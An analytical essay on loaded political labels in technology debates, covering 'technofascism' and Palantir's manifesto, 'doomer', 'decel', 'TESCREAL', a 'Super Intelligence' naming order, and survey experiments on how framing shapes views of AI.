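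The manifesto begins with the claim that technology companies owe the United States "a moral debt" for their success. The company says engineers should repay it by working on defence, because the atomic age "is ending" and deterrence will come to depend on AI. It argues that America's enemies will build AI weapons without stopping for "theatrical debates", so America must build them too. It also wants the country to consider conscription, and says the "postwar neutering" of Germany and Japan "must be undone". The most controversial points, at the end, are that some cultures have proved "regressive and harmful" and that Americans must resist "a vacant and hollow pluralism".

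Cas Mudde, a Dutch political scientist who studies populism and the far right, called the post "Technofascism pure!" He read it as a call for an authoritarian United States to dominate the world and for technology surveillance companies to control it, according to DW's *Palantir* (2026). The economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, wrote, "If Evil could tweet, this is what it would!" Karpf (2026) wrote in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat* that the ranking of cultures would suit "a modern-day Mussolini regime".

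The manifesto has fewer of the features on Paxton's list than its critics suggest. It has a strong sense of national decline, and its demand for a shared culture and national service has something of the cult of unity. But it has no party behind it, and the points that critics quote don't propose to cancel elections, ban opponents or expel anyone. It celebrates military power, but one of its points is that people should pause and not rejoice when they defeat an enemy, which is close to the opposite of redemptive violence. Its proposal to rearm Germany and Japan would strengthen two allies that could then defend themselves without America.

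Fuchs's four features fit more closely. The manifesto is nationalist and divides the world into America's side and its adversaries. It also treats military service as a model of citizenship, though a draft that makes everyone share the risk of war is not necessarily patriarchal. On Fuchs's terms, that would make the text authoritarian at most, because he reserves "fascist" for people who organise terror.

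Critics can reply that Palantir's products matter more than its posts. The company has worked for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement since 2011, and in 2025 it received a $30 million contract, awarded without competition, for a system that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations. Its Gotham software helps police forces and intelligence agencies combine information about individuals. These tools would be extremely useful to a fascist government, but also to a democratic one looking for murderers, so whether they count as fascist infrastructure depends on what the law lets officials do with them. Toscano's claim that the software would make repression easier is well supported. Sadowski's claim about the company's purpose "from inception" needs evidence of what its founders intended, which the software's usefulness doesn't provide.

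Palantir's defence is partly in the manifesto itself. If hostile states are going to build AI weapons anyway, a democracy that refuses to build them may become unable to protect itself. Many people who are far from fascist have accepted a similar argument since Russia invaded Ukraine, including the German governments that have been rearming their country. Democrats have argued for conscription too. The late congressman Charles Rangel of New York wanted to bring back the draft because he thought politicians would start fewer wars if everyone's children might have to fight.

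Karp has defended the company in more personal terms. He has long called himself a Democrat, and after the November elections he told Politico that he knew more about being a progressive "than almost anybody on the planet" and that Palantir's products were "essentially progressive". Toscano reports these claims with obvious disbelief. Someone can vote for Democrats and still run a company that helps an authoritarian government, so Karp's party loyalty doesn't answer Mudde.

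His remark does support another explanation, which is that the manifesto was mainly a sales pitch, as Karpf reads it. Palantir was valued at more than 230 times its annual profit, and it needed enormous government contracts to justify that price. In April, with Republicans in charge, it published a text showing that it disliked the same people as the Trump administration. Seven months later, with Democrats about to control Congress, its chief executive was describing its products as progressive. Karpf still calls the April text "gaudy techno-fascism", and thinks its main purpose was to be gaudy. Saying fascist-sounding things for money may be no better morally than believing them, but only a true believer would keep saying them once it became unprofitable.

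### Shekhovtsov's alternative

The political scientist Anton Shekhovtsov, who studies the European far right, thinks the term "techno-fascism" is misleading, and that people who misunderstand the threat will resist it badly. Shekhovtsov (2026), in *Worse than Fascism*, prefers "techno-oligarchy" and sets out eight differences. These are among the main ones:

- Fascists glorify a nation or race, while techno-oligarchs care about individuals and what they are economically worth.
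- Fascists persecute people for what they are. Techno-oligarchs attack whoever tries to oversee them, so nobody is permanently a target and nobody is permanently safe.
- Fascists want a supreme state. Techno-oligarchs strip the state of its welfare and protective functions but keep its power to punish, leaving "a shell that coerces without caring".
- Fascists promise every member of the favoured group a share in the future, while techno-oligarchs reserve the future, including longer lives, for those who can afford it.
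- Fascists ban books, and people know which books they have banned. Techno-oligarchs adjust secret algorithms, and users can't tell what has disappeared.
- Fascists spy on people to enforce loyalty. Techno-oligarchs collect data to make money and to predict dissent before it happens.

He says that none of this excuses fascism and that techno-oligarchs have not committed crimes on anything like its scale. He means that the logic of their project could lead somewhere even fascists could not go.

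His best point is the contrast between a nation and a market, which Durán's book unintentionally supports. The book describes men who want to leave the nation-state behind, buy their own territory and owe loyalty to no country, whereas fascists worshipped the nation and many died for it. If Durán is right about what these men want, "fascism" is probably the wrong word for it.

But Shekhovtsov's description fits Palantir badly, because a company that wants conscription, a shared national culture and engineers who repay their debt to their country is not trying to abolish the collective. Some people on the technology right want to escape from the nation, while others want to arm it. Thiel, who co-founded Palantir and also admired *The Sovereign Individual*, has backed both projects. Neither "technofascism" nor "techno-oligarchy" describes both well.

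"Worse than fascism" also needs far more support than the list provides. Fascist regimes murdered millions of people, whereas Shekhovtsov is projecting where present trends lead, and several of his contrasts describe abilities that remain uncertain, such as preventing dissent by predicting it. His replacement is more alarmist, in the ordinary sense, than the word he rejects.

### Other objections and Barrett's review

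Some critics of the word are on the left. The French essay *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme / From Technofascism to Vectofascism* argues that "technofascism" has become common in the news and that its popularity shows its conceptual weakness. According to the essay, the word offers an immediate, almost journalistic reading of events, in which billionaires stand beside an authoritarian president. The differences between Mimura's officials, Dillet's deregulators and Durán's cult are better evidence of that weakness than popularity, since people also repeat useful words.

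The right-wing objection is that close ties between companies and government are normal. A City Journal reviewer of *Muskism*, a 2026 book by the historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff, asks how they can object to the government enriching Musk when they praise Joe Biden's domestic agenda, which included federal loans to private companies and vast tax credits. The objection works against anyone who treats every partnership between business and the state as a step towards fascism. It is less effective against the complaint that the government depends on one owner, because a tax credit that any qualifying company can claim gives no single owner power over the government.

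Slobodian and Tarnoff avoid part of the problem by choosing a new name. "Muskism" is their counterpart to "Fordism", the system of mass production and rising wages that historians associate with Henry Ford. Ford promised ordinary families a car and a better life, while Musk, they argue, promises states and individuals more self-reliance if they connect to his infrastructure. Slobodian told ECPS, in *Prof. Slobodian*, that this order rests on "a cybernetic understanding of human society" shaped by digital networks and AI. The comparison with Ford also helps with the argument about fascism, because historians use separate words for his politics and his factories, even though he was a virulent antisemite whom Hitler admired.

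In *Thinking About the 'Tech Fascists' and What to Do About Them*, Paul Barrett (2026) reviews *Muskism* together with Durán's *The Nerd Reich*. He first asks whether anybody needs more books about the philosophies of Musk and Thiel, and decides that their money and government contracts justify the attention. He puts "tech fascists" in quotation marks in his title but spends little time on whether the term is accurate, and his own language is harsh, with "crackpots and bigots" as a heading. His main criticism of *The Nerd Reich* is that the publisher presents it as a book about Silicon Valley, but it is mostly about Thiel, with too much on *The Sovereign Individual*. He finds the comparison with Fordism the most valuable idea in *Muskism*.

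Neither Durán nor Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff, who wrote *Muskism*, seem to have answered him directly. Twelve days after the review, though, Durán defended his thesis at the New York event. He admitted it "sounds conspiratorial" at first, but said he tells much of the story in the billionaires' own words, because they write long manifestos and record six-hour podcasts.

This is a good defence against the charge that he made it up, since Yarvin does want to replace democracy with a corporate dictatorship and Thiel did write the words attributed to him. But it doesn't answer Barrett's point about scope, because a few men's quotations can't show what thousands of founders, investors and engineers believe. Even an accurate quotation can also mislead without its context. For example, critics often mention that Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto names Filippo Marinetti, an Italian futurist who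 praised war and helped to found Mussolini's movement, among its "patron saints". His inclusion was probably deliberate, but critics less often mention that the list has more than fifty names, including Ada Lovelace, Bertrand Russell and Andy Warhol.

The word can also end an argument too early. A reader who has decided that Palantir's manifesto is fascist may not go on to ask whether a military draft would make politicians more cautious about war, or whether Germany's weakness encouraged Russia. Those questions need answers whatever one thinks of Karp. But refusing ever to use the word would prevent people from recognising fascism if it returned.

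### Does Europe need the word to leave Palantir?

Mudde used the word to argue for a particular policy. Europe, he wrote, should stop any new cooperation with Palantir and "should divest from this technofascist company ASAP!" A rule that kept governments from buying its software would have immediate effects in Germany, where police in several states use versions of it. North Rhine-Westphalia's contract was due to expire in October 2026, and the state invited Palantir and its competitors to bid for the next one. Mudde's argument is roughly this:

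1. Palantir holds technofascist views.
2. Governments should not depend on companies that hold such views.
3. So European governments should stop using Palantir.

The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't need the first premise. A German official could reason that police software contains sensitive information about millions of people, that replacing it becomes harder every year, and that its supplier has publicly declared a debt to the United States. If Washington and Berlin fell out, the supplier might side with Washington. That argument relies only on contracts and Palantir's own manifesto, and Karp could accept all of it without admitting to fascism.

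German judges have already restricted police use of data-analysis software without judging anyone's ideology. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that laws in Hesse, where police used Palantir's software, and in Hamburg gave the police too much freedom to analyse personal data automatically. The court objected to the power the laws gave the police, and that objection would have applied whoever had written the software.

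The word may even weaken Mudde's case. If the argument for leaving Palantir rests on technofascism, the company can respond by appointing a progressive chief executive, and a minister who finds "fascist" exaggerated can dismiss the rest of the argument too. A ban on technofascist suppliers would also allow an American competitor whose leaders hold liberal views, even if it had the same access to police files and the same exposure to orders from Washington.

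## How the labels work and what is known of their effects

When Cas Mudde called Palantir technofascist, he described the company and condemned it in one word. The word describes Palantir as combining technology with authoritarian politics, and "fascist" makes it a condemnation because hardly anyone thinks fascism is acceptable. A reader who accepts the description will usually accept the condemnation too, without hearing a separate argument for it. Everyday words can work the same way. If one neighbour calls a man who rarely spends money "thrifty" and another calls him "stingy", the second has criticised him without giving a reason.

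### Persuasive definition

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson explained this by separating two kinds of meaning. A word's descriptive meaning is, roughly, what it leads people to believe about a thing, and its emotive meaning is the feeling it expresses or arouses. His rough test for telling them apart, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, is to replace the word with a less emotional phrase that describes the same thing. Most Americans feel warmer about "democracy" than about "government where rule is by popular vote", and the difference is due to emotive meaning.

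In 1938 Stevenson described persuasive definition, in which a speaker gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but leaves its emotive meaning largely unchanged. Aberdein's *Persuasive Definition* (1997) illustrates this with a joke from an Aldous Huxley novel about brewers who praise "true temperance", by which they mean claret with every meal and three double whiskies after dinner. The brewers use people's respect for temperance to promote drinking. A speaker can also keep what a word refers to and change how people feel about it.

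Neither move is always deceptive. Gandhi reportedly defined victory as an outcome in which the defeated do not hate the victor. That misleads nobody, because it is plainly meant to start an argument about what winning is for. Aberdein thinks a persuasive definition is fair if speakers make clear that it comes from their own theory, defend that theory, and justify using the old word for the new meaning instead of coining another. By that standard, a writer may call opposition to regulation technofascist, but has to tell readers that the word now covers many free-market economists and explain why they deserve a name that people associate with Mussolini.

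### How "doomer" turns an estimate into a kind of person

In the 2000s, people on internet forums used "doomer" for those who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation. In 2018 the word became the name of a cartoon of a depressed young man with a cigarette. By 2023 accelerationists and others were using it for people worried about AI, and it still brings the cartoon to mind.

The word merges an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, a view about what governments should do, and a temperament. These don't have to go together. Dario Amodei puts the risk at 10–25%, but he runs an AI company and has written hopefully about AI curing most diseases. Steven Pinker wants governments to regulate AI, though he thinks most doom scenarios are preposterous.

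Suppose a cheerful engineer says there is a 15% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and that companies should have to publish their safety tests. A critic calls her a doomer without disputing either claim. Listeners may then think that she expects a catastrophe, though she considers one unlikely, and that she wants to stop AI, though she asked only for disclosure. They may also attribute her estimate to gloom and see no need to check it.

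The noun also makes it harder for her to change her mind. If she is known as a doomer and lowers her estimate from 15% to 5% after reading new evidence, she also leaves a group that may include her friends, and her opponents will celebrate. The investor Paul Graham argued in a 2009 essay that people rarely argue well about anything that has become part of their identity. If he is right, calling people doomers makes them less likely to revise their estimates, and people who call themselves sceptics run the same risk.

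There is no agreed threshold for calling someone a doomer. Some people reserve the word for those who put the chance of catastrophe above about 80%, while others use it for anyone who thinks the danger is worth worrying about. Roughly two-fifths to half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were doomers if 10% is enough, but at most about a fifth could be if the threshold is 80%, because the average answer to one of the survey's extinction questions was about 16%.

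Defenders of the word say they need a short name for people who think catastrophe is likely, expect technical fixes to fail and want development to stop. Such people exist and tend to know one another. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that "AI safety" had come to include too much unrelated work and promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, but few people adopted it. "AI pessimist" is politer, but it would also cover Timnit Gebru, who thinks AI does great harm but rejects the talk of extinction. A writer can avoid the problem in a few more words by giving the person's risk estimate and preferred policy, such as "thinks the risk is about 20% and wants a pause".

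### Four other labels

| Label | Who coined or revived it | Whom it covers | Who accepts it | Neutral substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | Oil-shortage forums, then a 2018 meme; critics of AI safety revived it by 2023 | People worried about an AI catastrophe, with no agreed threshold | A few, such as the podcaster Liron Shapira | The person's estimate and policy |
| Decel | Effective accelerationists, around 2022 | Anyone who wants AI development to go more slowly | Almost nobody | "Supporter of a pause" or "of regulation" |
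| Luddite | English textile workers in 1811; recent writers on technology revived it | Anyone who resists a new technology | Some critics of technology, with pride | "Opponent of" the particular machine or use |
| TESCREAL | Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, in 2023 | Seven overlapping movements | Marc Andreessen, at least once | The name of the movement in question |
| Technofascist | Janis Mimura, for 1930s Japan; critics of Trump and Silicon Valley revived it in 2025 | Officials, companies or billionaires, depending on the author | Nobody prominent | "Authoritarian", or an account of a company's ties to the state |

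"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is narrower than "doomer" because it concerns only policy. Somebody who thinks AI is harmless but wants to protect jobs could be a decel. The word also rhymes with "incel", an insulting word for sexually frustrated men, which is probably part of its appeal.

The original Luddites mostly wanted better terms from employers. In 1811 stocking-makers around Nottingham began breaking the machines of employers who cut pay, hired untrained workers or made shoddy goods, and they often spared machines whose owners paid the agreed rates. Wool-finishers in Yorkshire, however, wanted to get rid of the shearing machines that were replacing them. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and Luddites murdered the mill owner William Horsfall. The Nottingham men had more in common with a trade union than with Peter Thiel's "luddite who wants to stop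 all science". The technology journalist Brian Merchant defended the Luddites in a 2023 book and calls himself one.

"TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of most of these movements hope that technology will transform humanity or spread it through space. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and Gebru argued in a 2024 paper that the movements have roots in eugenics and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. A new acronym arouses little feeling by itself, so most of the negative feeling this one arouses comes from the connection with eugenics.

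The overlap is real in some cases. Nick Bostrom, for example, co-founded a transhumanist association in 1998 and helped to develop longtermism. But many effective altruists give to malaria charities and have no interest in living forever. The label also covers both Andreessen, who wants AI developed as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky, who wants to ban it. Torres and Gebru can reply that both men think superhuman AI will decide humanity's future. That is a good reason to compare them, but a reader can't learn from the label alone what either man wants done.

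### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes its instruction that they "will not acknowledge" the old terms. A week earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

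Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so even a spam filter qualifies. Replacing "AI" with the new name is Stevenson's reverse case, since the name refers to the same things and changes only the feeling it evokes. But "superintelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. It usually means a machine that surpasses the best human minds at nearly everything. The order is an ordinary persuasive definition when compared with that usual meaning, because it applies an impressive word to much less impressive things.

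This could cause confusion. A senator who wants to ban superintelligence means a machine that could outwit humanity, but an official who follows the order would take the term to include software that sorts mail. Giella quotes Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, as promising that Congress will use "SI" only for models near or past the higher standard. Governor Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

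Trump has described people who still say "AI" as "the enemy", which makes the choice of term a test of loyalty. Parts of his own government still use "AI". On one page, the State Department describes its supply-chain initiative as an effort on Super Intelligence but then uses "AI" four times, and half of the 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement include the term.

The name may not make people feel the way Trump wants, either. Two weeks after he called an AI takeover a hoax, he gave the technology the name that safety advocates use for what they fear most. On 4 December he said the technology was super, but that "sometimes it might be too super" and people had to be a little careful.

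### What experiments have found

No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to "doomer", "decel", "TESCREAL", "technofascist" or "Super Intelligence" compared with a neutral term. The closest evidence comes from studies of longer texts about AI and of loaded words in other fields.

In May 2024 researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, others read a matching article on its risks, and a control group read only a brief definition of AI. Participants rated AI's likely effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life on a seven-point scale. The favourable article raised the ratings by 0.40 points and the unfavourable one lowered them by 0.80. The unfavourable article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the favourable one did not reduce it. The researchers removed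 anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not screen the control group this way because it had no article. Some of the difference between the article groups and the control group may therefore come from the removal of impatient readers from the article groups alone.

Shorter messages had much less effect. In an earlier American experiment, 58% of people who read no message about AI supported its development, compared with 59% of those who read one sentence about AI solving many of the world's problems and 55% of those who read that it could "spell the end of humanity". A label is even shorter, although people may hear it thousands of times. Word choice can also matter within a longer text. In a German experiment with 862 people, readers trusted AI more when an article described it in machine-like terms than in human-like ones.

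In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared the subjects campaigners can choose, drawing on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI low on a list of important problems, but 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about jobs.

In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. Even 18- to 24-year-olds, who found existential risk more compelling than most groups did, ranked it fourth out of six.

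This method makes people choose between messages, so it ranks them well but doesn't measure how strong each one is. A message that ranks last could still be strong, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. Participants didn't have to act on the messages, for example by signing a petition or ringing a politician. Two of the researchers also work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. Still, the result counts against the view that safety advocates talk about extinction because it works, since an advocate who only wanted to stir people up would talk about jobs.

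Researchers in other fields have tested the effects of single words. In 2011 Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues reported that 44% of Republicans agreed that "global warming" was real, but 60% agreed when asked about "climate change". About 87% of Democrats agreed with either wording. The psychologist Michael Wood tested a more insulting label in 2016. In his first experiment, 150 people found claims no less likely when he called them "conspiracy theories" than when he called them "ideas". In his second, 802 people read a news article about invented corruption allegations, and the label again made no difference.

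A loaded term can therefore change answers a lot, not at all, or only among people whose party has already taken a side. "Doomer" may mostly affect people who already dislike safety advocates, but that is a guess. A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could show everyone the same short argument, attribute it at random to "an AI doomer", "an AI safety advocate" or "a researcher who puts the risk at 20%", and ask how convincing it was. With about 400 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between two groups (a fifth of a standard deviation).

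### "Fascist" and political violence

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk as he spoke at a university in Utah. That evening Trump said that the "radical left" had compared people like Kirk to Nazis, and that such rhetoric was "directly responsible" for terrorism in the United States. Two days later Utah's governor said investigators had found an unfired cartridge engraved "Hey fascist! Catch!"

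The charge resembles the one made against doomers after the attack on Sam Altman's home, but it is stronger in one respect. People who believe that AI will kill everyone still have to decide whom to stop and how. "Fascist" is a label for a particular person, and it reminds people of a war in which killing fascists was heroic, so a listener who takes it literally can more easily come to see violence as justified.

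Kirk's case is weaker evidence than the engraving suggests. Prosecutors charged Tyler Robinson, then 22, with the murder and quoted messages in which he allegedly said he had had enough of Kirk's "hatred". He also allegedly called the engravings "mostly a big meme", and some of the others were plainly internet jokes. Whoever engraved the cartridge knew of the accusation, but Kirk might have been killed even if nobody had made it.

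Research on violent language gives the charge limited support. The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe reported in 2014 that mildly violent metaphors, such as politicians "fighting" for a cause, increased support for political violence mainly among people with aggressive personalities. He did not test the word "fascist", and approving of violence in a survey is very different from committing it.

Like the charge against doomers, this one also applies to people who make it. Trump called Kamala Harris a fascist during the 2024 campaign. When he called opponents of AI "Treasonists", he was accusing them of treason, which can carry the death penalty.

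American law protects all of this speech unless it meets the Supreme Court's strict test for incitement, and people who think a politician really is a fascist need to be able to say so. They can lower the risk by saying what the person did and what lawful remedy they want. Unlike "Palantir is fascist," the statement "Palantir built a system for tracking deportations, and Congress should cancel the contract" gives an angry listener something to ask a representative for.

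### A test for using a label fairly

Anyone about to use one of these labels can ask four questions:

1. **Does the argument survive a neutral description?** The case for dropping Palantir does, because it can rest on contracts and data alone. An argument that fails without the label depended on the feeling that the word arouses.
2. **What would show that the label is wrong?** A critic who calls Amodei a doomer should be able to say how low his estimate would have to be for the word not to apply. A critic who has no answer is only expressing dislike.
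3. **Would the speaker apply it to an ally?** Anyone who thinks a 10% estimate makes a person a doomer has to include Elon Musk, who has put the risk of annihilation at 10–20%.
4. **Does the audience know the definition?** Jonathan Durand Folco spends an essay explaining what he means by technofascism, so readers can disagree with him intelligently. Mudde's post left them to supply a meaning of their own. A short post seldom has room for a definition, which is a good reason to choose a plainer word there.
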